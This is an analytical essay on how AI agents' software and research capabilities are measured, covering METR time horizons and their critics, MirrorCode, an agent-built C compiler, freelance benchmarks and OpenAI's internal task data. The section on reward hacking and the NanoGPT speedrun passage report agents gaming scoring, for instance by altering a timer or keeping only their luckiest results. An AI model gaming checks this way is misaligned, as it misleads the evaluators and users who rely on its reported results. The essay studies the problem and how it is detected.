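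The time people take to do a task predicts fairly well how often models succeed at it. Across METR's tasks, the logarithm of that time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. But Marcus and Davis are right that you can't tell from a time horizon which tasks a model can do. GPT-5, for example, had a mixed record on two-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues accept that a horizon always depends on the tasks and people used to measure it.

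Marcus and Davis also point out that the study covered only software, while people on social media applied it to all mental work. METR's later *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives rougher estimates for other fields. It reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming, doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model's horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to what it can do in an office job, even if the trend is similar.

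### Whether the times are right

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the study. He treats the unrealistic tasks as a lesser problem, but notes that no model exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half of them, and suggests that this should have been the main result. METR has since found more evidence that unrealistic tasks are a problem. In its *Research Update* (2025), agents attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because of problems with tests, formatting or quality.

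Witkin also suspects contamination. By his count, about a third of the HCAST task families he could identify have public solutions. In 2026, METR recalculated the horizons without the tasks it had published, and most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, mainly because it had done very well on RE-Bench, all of which is public. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Given these results, contamination is unlikely to explain the overall trend, although the recalculation may have left in tasks whose solutions are available elsewhere.

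Witkin's main complaint is about the people METR timed, whom it found largely through its employees' professional contacts. METR had times from only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid people $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed, so most of them earned more by working slowly. Witkin also cites the gap between contractors and maintainers, and concludes that the human times are too long and that the models' time horizons are therefore too long as well.

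METR agrees that its times are probably longer than an expert who knows the project would need. But METR also shortens the times by leaving out failed attempts and by using geometric means. Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would have been about 25% longer. The times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

Random errors in task lengths have little effect on the trend. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task's length by a random factor, based on how much people's times varied, their forecast hardly changed. Witkin's better argument is that the errors may not be random. If experts would be only slightly faster than METR's contractors on short tasks but many times faster on long ones, the real growth in horizons is slower than the graph shows.

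Kwa answers, in METR's list of limitations, that the tasks cover such a wide range of lengths, a factor of about 10,000, that such an error would not change the doubling time much. If the times were correct for two-second tasks but ten times too long for two-hour tasks, the growth from GPT-2 to o3 would shrink from a factor of 3,300 to about 330, and the doubling time would lengthen from 207 days to about 290. That is a real difference, but horizons would still double in under ten months, so Witkin's conclusion that the graph should not change anyone's views at all is too strong.

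The apparent speed-up since 2024 is much more sensitive to this kind of error, because horizons grew by a factor of only 13 from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to o3. If the human times for two-hour tasks were too long by a factor of two relative to those for ten-minute tasks, the true doubling time over this period would be more than a third longer than the measured one. Human times for most of the longer tasks are estimates, and METR acknowledges that it could therefore be misjudging the acceleration.

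## Longer tasks and judgement: the time horizon in 2026

By late 2025, METR was running short of hard tasks. The tasks that drove its original calculation had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 already had an estimated 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, with a confidence interval from under two hours to 21 hours.

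### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the original study, removed 15 tasks, and changed the definition or the human time of 53 others. Most of the tasks it removed or redefined were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, and the other 26 times are estimates.

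METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. These are six of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
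| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes (44 to 144) | 101 minutes (58 to 170) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |

The additional long tasks reduced the uncertainty most at the upper end. The upper limit for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so growth looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 to 89 when measured since 2024. The models were mostly the same, so the tasks account for most of the change. METR had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A recent doubling time quoted to the nearest week therefore partly reflects METR's choice of tasks. The long-run doubling time,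 which still relies on the old estimates for the earliest models, stayed at 196 days.

METR also switched the software that runs the agents from its own system to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed, but this mattered much less. Of five models METR compared on the old tasks, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old system, perhaps because its scaffold happened to suit them. On the new suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with one system and 119 with the other.

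### Models at the top of the scale

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026, and in March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon of Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. David Rein of METR warned on Twitter against reading too much into the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

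The result still surprised some people who follow these numbers closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra recalls that a month earlier, her median forecast for the best model at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 had apparently covered more than half of the doublings in that median forecast before spring. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, and the interval is wide enough to justify her caution. Its lower end is about where Opus 4.5 already was, and its upper end is far beyond her 80th percentile for the end of the year.

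The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's formula shows the effect. Suppose the suite has ten tasks that take people 16 hours, and nothing longer. With a slope of β = 0.86, models with different horizons should pass this many of them on average:

| 50% time horizon | Expected passes out of ten |
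|---|---|
| 5 hours | 2.7 |
| 12 hours | 4.4 |
| 24 hours | 5.9 |
| 66 hours | 7.7 |
| 132 hours | 8.6 |

A model's estimated horizon doubles from 12 to 24 hours if it passes one and a half more tasks, and from 66 to 132 hours if it passes less than one more. At that level, a single task that happens to suit the model, or that is scored incorrectly, could double the estimate. If a model passed every task in the suite, the curve would keep fitting better as the horizon increased, so METR could not give a useful upper bound. It could still give a useful lower bound, because a model with a short horizon would be very unlikely to pass so many long tasks.

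The error METR corrected in March was in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Such penalties have the most influence where data are scarce, and there are few examples of a very strong model failing long tasks.

On May 8 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The model was at the upper edge of the reliable range. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter post, describes excited talk on social media of AI "taking off" and repeats METR's caution about noise. The measurement supports the conclusion that Mythos Preview could do some software tasks that take people about two working days. The suite could not show whether the model's true horizon was 16 hours or several times that.

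At that point, METR had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It has limited capacity and publishes an estimate only when it is confident in the number.

### Whether overlapping intervals make the chart useless

The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the intervals are too wide to separate models that obviously differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was clearly more capable, yet their intervals overlap substantially. The author accepts that the chart shows a trend over several years, but not over shorter periods.

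This is true of the size of the gaps between models, but less true of their order. METR's intervals mostly show how far an estimate might move if METR had used different tasks, and models tested on the same tasks share much of that error. If one model passes nearly every task another passes and many more, it is probably better, even if their intervals overlap. But this comparison can't settle whether Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead of the trend or a year ahead of it, which was the question people were asking in early 2026.

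Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR paid its contractors $50 to $100 an hour, so three successful attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000 in wages, before bonuses. People failed about half of their attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so the total would be higher. For 50 such tasks, wages for the successful attempts alone would total $300,000 to $600,000, and METR would have to find skilled engineers willing to spend a full week on each attempt. Estimating the lengths avoids this cost but adds uncertainty at the lengths that matter most for new models.

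Testing a model takes less human time. METR tries out scaffolds on a small development set, then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could finish in a day, but in practice an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check the results.

### Checking for reward hacking

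They check for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. For example, an agent asked to make a program faster might alter the timer. An automatic grader might accept this, though a person who read the code would not.

METR uses keyword searches, language models that read the records, and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review these runs, and METR changes the scores where necessary before fitting the curve. It also checks whether the agent had a large enough text budget, since an agent that ran out could fail a task it was able to do.

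These reviews can substantially change the estimate for a strong model. In the example with ten 16-hour tasks, a model with a 12-hour horizon that passed one or two extra tasks by cheating would appear to have a 24-hour horizon. Reviewers look closely only at flagged runs, so a hack that nobody flags counts as a success. Removing tasks that are easy to exploit, as METR did in Time Horizon 1.1, prevents some of these hacks, but someone has to notice the weakness first.

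### How well the trend holds up

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few people or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) recalculated the horizons with uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and the intervals around the models' horizons became 14% wider.

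The horizons themselves were less stable. People differ a lot in how long they take to do the same task. If METR's task times were all too long or all too short by a typical amount of that variation, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, and Opus 4.5's could be anywhere from 2.3 to 12 hours. The growth rate would stay the same. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

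When ErnestScribbler also counted the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. This correction lengthens the human times, which Witkin had argued were already too long.

ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias because METR has not released the necessary data. If METR's stronger contractors tended to take the harder tasks, the times for those tasks are too short relative to the times for easier ones. Growth would then be faster than the chart shows, whereas Witkin suspected an error that would mean it was slower.

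METR's formula assumes that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. He used item response theory to estimate how hard the 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are therefore hardly any harder for models than tasks that take 2, and going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian's version also predicted results on held-out data better than METR's formula did.

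This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive. Horizons rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and most of that climb was over the flat stretch. But the flat stretch doesn't explain the faster growth that followed. In the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, METR's estimate rose from 60 minutes to 320, all of it on the steeper part of the curve. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. The comparison rests on only two models, and the interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, but progress in 2025 was probably faster than the average of one doubling every seven months.

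### Why half the time, and not 99%

Marcus has objected that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Few employers would keep an engineer whose work failed that often, and the choice of threshold makes an enormous difference to the number. With a slope of β = 0.86, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has these horizons at higher levels of reliability:

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
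| 80% | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 99% | about 3½ minutes |

The last figure is only an illustration, because it comes from extending a formula into a region where it fits badly. But it shows why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. A model that succeeds 98% of the time should fail 12 runs in 600, and one that succeeds 99% of the time should fail 6, so the two would be hard to tell apart even after hundreds of runs.

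Broken tasks would also dominate a time horizon measured at a very high success rate. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a fault, a perfect model scores 99%. The audits of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, found that a far larger share of its tasks were faulty. A few broken tasks distort a time horizon measured at 50% much less.

METR adds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. That is a reasonable answer about the trend, but it doesn't refute Marcus's point about usefulness. A 50% success rate is valuable when someone can easily check the result and run the agent again, for example when a good set of tests already exists. Work that nobody will check is closer to what independence means for a senior engineer, and it requires a success rate too high for METR to measure the horizon.

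### Work that a program cannot grade

METR's tasks have another weakness that more tasks of the same kind would not fix. Any task with an automatic grader could also be used to train models by reinforcement learning. METR published an argument in January 2026 that such tasks therefore tend to overstate how well models do on real work. To avoid this, an evaluator would have to build tasks more realistic than those AI companies train on, which is hard for a small nonprofit.

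Real jobs differ in other ways too. As Lee points out, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, the goals may change, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Senior work in particular has these features, and a program can't easily score any of them.

METR tried to address both problems in its next update, on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research and development. Two weeks earlier, METR had looked at that subject from inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The new suite, TH2, has tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

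Progress remained exponential on work with a clear test of success, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The human completion times for the new long tasks are estimates, so the doubts about METR's earlier long tasks also apply to these.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and did not consider any of them useful. The task resembles the second criterion for senior-level work, handling an unclear request, because the model has to decide what is worth measuring and how to measure it. It also has to satisfy experts who will notice a design that looks plausible but would not work.

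METR nevertheless describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". This seems at odds with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps a competent attempt is enough to meet the bar, but METR's researchers would need a better design before spending time building it. Human engineers also produce many proposals that nobody takes up, so the failure would be easier to interpret if we knew how often people succeed at the same assignment.

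The other judgement task, rating philosophical arguments, does have a human comparison, and models fell short of human performance. Philosophy is far from software, but engineering requires a closely related skill. A senior engineer reviewing a colleague's design has to tell a sound case from a merely well-written one, usually without a test to run.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist not involved in METR's work, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks. OpenAI similarly reported in the same week that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about what that gap means. It could come from missing context, poorer judgement, or the real tasks being harder.

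METR has a long series of comparable results for its time horizon, but nothing similar for either judgement task. An expert has to score each design, and experts' standards may shift as models improve. Matt Putz, a researcher on the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

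## Building whole programs and completing paid projects

A complete program usually takes people weeks or months to write, longer than nearly all the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. In 2026 several groups gave models projects of that size. The easiest to score are those that ask for a copy of existing software, because a grader can compare the copy with the original.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

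MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether a model can rebuild a program without seeing its code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including small command-line tools, interpreters for programming languages, and software for cryptography, compression and biology. METR, which helped pay for the work, announced the first results in April 2026 as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks (Rein, 2026; *MirrorCode*).

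The model can run the original program any number of times, with any input, and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can score its own code against those tests at any point. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download other people's libraries.

When the model has finished, the grader copies its code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the new program can't call the old one. The grader checks that both programs produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the model, so it can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current set-up.

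Epoch AI's main example of success is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, and the failed test was for a rarely used command that edits dates. That is a failure under the benchmark's rule, but Epoch reasonably calls the result near-perfect.

The comparison with people is much rougher because it relies on an estimate rather than a measured time. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for gotree. At 40 hours a week and the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its contractors, the job would cost $4,000 to $68,000. Even the lowest figure is 16 times what the model cost, so the model would still be far cheaper if the estimate were several times too high.

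Opus 4.7 led the benchmark in mid-2026 with 56%, according to The Decoder, and every model failed on the most complex programs. The researchers, quoted in Clark (2026), estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Models don't seem to fail on the large programs for lack of persistence, since an agent worked on one of the biggest for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

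Epoch AI's public leaderboard now uses only the 15 medium and large programs. Models write most of them twice, once in Go, a popular language, and once in Ada, which has far less public code to learn from. Each attempt can take up to seven days. No model has fully solved this version, and its scores are not comparable with the 56%.

The targets are open-source programs, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch screened for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

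### What a complete specification takes away

A model rebuilding a program still has plenty of engineering to do, because it can't translate the old code piece by piece and has to work out a structure for the whole program. But somebody else has already decided what the program should do. If the documentation doesn't explain what happens when a file is empty, the model can quickly find out by running the original on an empty file.

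Most people who commission software can't offer anything like that. For example, a shop owner who wants a program to handle returned goods may not have thought about whether to refund a customer who has no receipt, or one who bought the item in a sale that has since ended. The owner may also give a different answer after seeing the first version. Dealing with such gaps is the second criterion for senior-level work.

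An exact specification also makes it easier for a model to work alone. A model that can compare its program with the right answer thousands of times will catch many of its own mistakes, and it can keep going for days without anyone checking its work. MirrorCode is therefore strong evidence of the size of job a model can handle, and decent evidence of how independently it can work when good feedback is available. It is almost no evidence of how well a model handles unclear requests, and it doesn't score code quality.

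Companies pay for this kind of work, for instance when they move old software to a newer programming language. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests models on rewriting programs in new languages. In late October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 69.8%, at about $76 per test. Prices varied much more than scores: GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.1% at $6.51 per test, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.7% at $113.

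### A C compiler written by sixteen agents

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler for the language C. Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, wanted it written from scratch in Rust and able to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code, for just under $20,000 in model use.

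A simple scaffold ran each agent in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. To claim a job, an agent wrote a text file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same job, the version-control system made the second choose another. No agent was in charge, and most picked the next obvious problem. Each new session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents had instructions to keep detailed notes on their progress.

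The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families. It also compiles large programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Opus 4.5 had previously written a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real-world project.

It still had serious defects:

- One stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors needs very compact 16-bit code. The compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so it hands this stage to GCC, the established open-source compiler.
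- Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a program ready to run, were unfinished and buggy. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
- The code it generates is less efficient than GCC's, even with all of its own optimisations on and all of GCC's off.
- It fails to build some projects, so it can't simply replace an ordinary compiler.

Towards the end of the project, within two weeks of its start, the agents also frequently broke working features when they added new ones or fixed bugs. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the defects but only partly succeeded. Software that can't grow without breaking falls short of the fifth criterion for senior-level work, responsibility over time.

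Carlini contributed to the result as well as the agents. He specified parts of the design, though not how to implement them, and put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents making new kinds of mistake. When they kept breaking old features, he set up automatic checks on every change. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design.

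His most important intervention came when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could take a different failing test. The kernel was a single enormous task, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. To give each agent its own bug to find, Carlini had most of the kernel's files compiled with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, the agent could switch some of them back to GCC and try again, narrowing down the fault.

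This only works if a correct compiler already exists. A team writing a compiler for a new language would have no GCC to compare with and no ready-made test suites. A large part of a senior engineer's job is dividing up the work and deciding how to check it. In this project a person did much of both, and the $20,000 doesn't include his time.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. In the passage Willison quotes, he compares it to "a competent textbook implementation", the kind a strong team of undergraduates might produce. That is about what one would expect from a model trained on public code, since compilers are among the best-documented programs. Lattner thinks AI is automating implementation, which makes designing and maintaining software more important.

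### A prototype operating system

For the launch of Fable 5.2 in November 2026, an Anthropic engineer asked the model to design a prototype operating system, and more than 1,000 agents spent eight days writing, testing and reviewing the code. The system boots, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* adds that it has drivers, storage, windows, a login screen and an installer.

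The agents probably had more to decide here than in the compiler project, because a new operating system doesn't have to behave like any existing one. That also makes the result harder to judge. The compiler can be tested on whether it builds Linux, but a prototype operating system can leave out whatever its makers choose. Starting up and showing a login screen is much easier than running other people's software reliably for a year.

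The headline in TechRadar comes from Tom Pritchard, a staff engineer (a rank above senior) at the online-shop company Shopify. He praises the model for refining a loose idea, and says that "within a few turns" he can usually tell it to go ahead and trust it to finish with little intervention. This is a customer's endorsement, so it deserves some caution. Pritchard is also a highly experienced engineer who helps decide what to build, and the model might do less well with a client who couldn't contribute as much.

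### Freelance jobs

Freelance marketplaces are a good source of realistic tasks, because each job has a price and a client who wanted the work done. SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published in February 2025, was an early attempt to use them. It has 1,488 software jobs from the marketplace Upwork, ranging from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature, for which clients had paid $1 million in total.

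In about half of the jobs, the model writes code. Engineers wrote tests for these jobs that click through the finished application in a browser, as a user would. Unlike some of SWE-bench's tests, they don't depend on what the model names its functions. In the other half, the model acts as a manager and chooses among several freelancers' proposals for fixing a problem. The grader compares its choice with the original manager's.

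Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing 26.2% of the coding jobs on the public portion of the benchmark and choosing the same proposal as the manager in 44.9% of the management jobs. The jobs it got right were worth about $208,000 out of a possible $500,800. No client paid the model, and one who had received this mixture of working and broken code would have had to find out which was which. The management jobs involve some design judgement, although choosing among finished proposals is easier than writing a good one.

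SWE-Lancer is no longer widely reported, and Anthropic's results table for Fable 5.2 doesn't include it. The table does include the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. This benchmark consists of 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed. The typical project took about 11.5 hours, but some much longer ones raised the average to nearly 29 hours. The typical price was $200.

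An agent gets the client's brief and any accompanying files, and must deliver a finished product. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Their verdicts are partly subjective, but human judges can mark down an ugly layout or a video that ends too soon.

In October 2025, the best agent passed only six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The other models in its table scored much lower, with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is about one project, but Fable 5.2's lead is much too large to be luck.

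Most of the projects in the index are in fields such as video and animation, graphic design, computer-aided design, architecture and audio. Only a minority involve programming, chiefly games and interactive displays of data. A model could therefore improve a great deal on the index without becoming a better software engineer. Fable 5.2's score on the index more than doubled from Fable 5.1's, while its score on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. Part of the gain on the index may come from skills other than programming, since Anthropic also advertises Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design, animation and video.

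Still, 41.3% is strong evidence that an agent can fairly often turn a client's brief into something usable without help. The judges preferred the professional's work on nearly three projects in five, so a client would need to inspect everything the agent delivered. The index also doesn't measure work after delivery. A freelancer would normally revise the project after hearing from the client, and someone might have to update a game or website for years.

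### When people become the better buy

A fixed pass mark doesn't show how much an agent spent or whether more money would have helped. METR (2026) tried to measure this with what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, over 82 records. The contest is a good test of optimisation because progress has been steady and anyone with the chips can check a new record. Some of its ideas, including a method called Muon, have spread to other AI training.

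To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. These took about 140 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record, which gave 10 hours per 1%. For the six records from the interviews, the model's estimates were well below what the contributors reported, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

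METR then gave six models five days and up to $10,000 each, including the cost of running the model and its experiments, to improve on a record from March 2026. People would be expected to gain about 4% for that money. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their versions, because training times vary by chance and the agents had kept their luckiest results. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to $3,300 for Opus 4.8.

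Even if an agent is good value for the first $3,000, running it again and again won't keep giving the same value. METR compares the task to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, but when it is run again, those apples are gone. People are slower but can reach more of the tree. The agents' results fit this picture, since most of their gains came early and then tailed off.

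The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs, as METR's own calculations show:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost may well be above $2,500, because METR could not fully count the time contributors spent thinking about and discussing ideas. One contributor put this at about 500 hours over a year. A higher human cost would make the agents look better, but their gains also include work the contest would not accept. METR showed the changes to the speedrun's maintainer, who judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's was fit to merge. The rejected changes included some that METR regards as a form of reward hacking, such as simplifying the training once the model was very close to the target.

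The maintainer liked some of the work, especially a redesign of how the program loads its data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its own timing records. He called most of the rest "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, mostly rearranging the same few settings, whereas human contributors more often change the model's structure or the surrounding software in ways that are useful elsewhere.

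METR's scaffold may have wasted money, since experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, but the curves suggest that cheaper runs would not have gained much more speed. The experiment also leaves out people working with an agent, who might do better than either alone. The measure may not last, because it assumes that an agent's progress tails off sooner than people's. If that stops being true, people will not become the better value at any budget.

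## Tasks from working teams, and what developers produce with AI

Benchmark designers usually drop tasks that are vague, impossible or hard to score, but people who use agents at work ask for whatever they need, however badly defined. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how often agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own staff. Other researchers have measured how much developers get done with AI, a measure that also reflects the time people spend directing agents and checking their work.

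### What OpenAI's researchers ask agents to do

OpenAI published its first figures in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), and an update in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The tasks are requests that members of its research organisation made to coding agents for their work. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It grouped the rest by an estimate of how long a person would take, and did not time anyone doing the same work.

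OpenAI changed its method for the November update, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The next table covers August to October and adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single activities, so they may overlap.

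| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Watching training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

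The tasks most like software engineering are in the lower half. An agent monitoring a training run mainly has to read measurements and notice problems, while an agent writing inference code has to make it fit into a large system that other people depend on.

Because of these differences, the overall success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. For example, if they succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of everything else, overall success rises from 36% to 57% when monitoring grows from a fifth of all tasks to three-fifths. OpenAI's September report shows a shift in this direction between January and August. Agents' output grew in every category, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, two of the kinds of work they do best. OpenAI cautions that the rise in the success rate since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate. Models also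 improved a great deal on fixed sets of tasks during those months, so better models probably explain much of the rise, but the published figures don't show how much.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research work for a human supervisor, even if the work would take a skilled person several days. Software companies expect entry-level engineers to do well-defined tasks under close direction. The agents' success rates fit that level better than a senior one, since in October they completed only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. In the months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of that length had involved at least one human intervention.

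People also supplied most of the ideas. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

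But agents have taken over some work from people. OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours.

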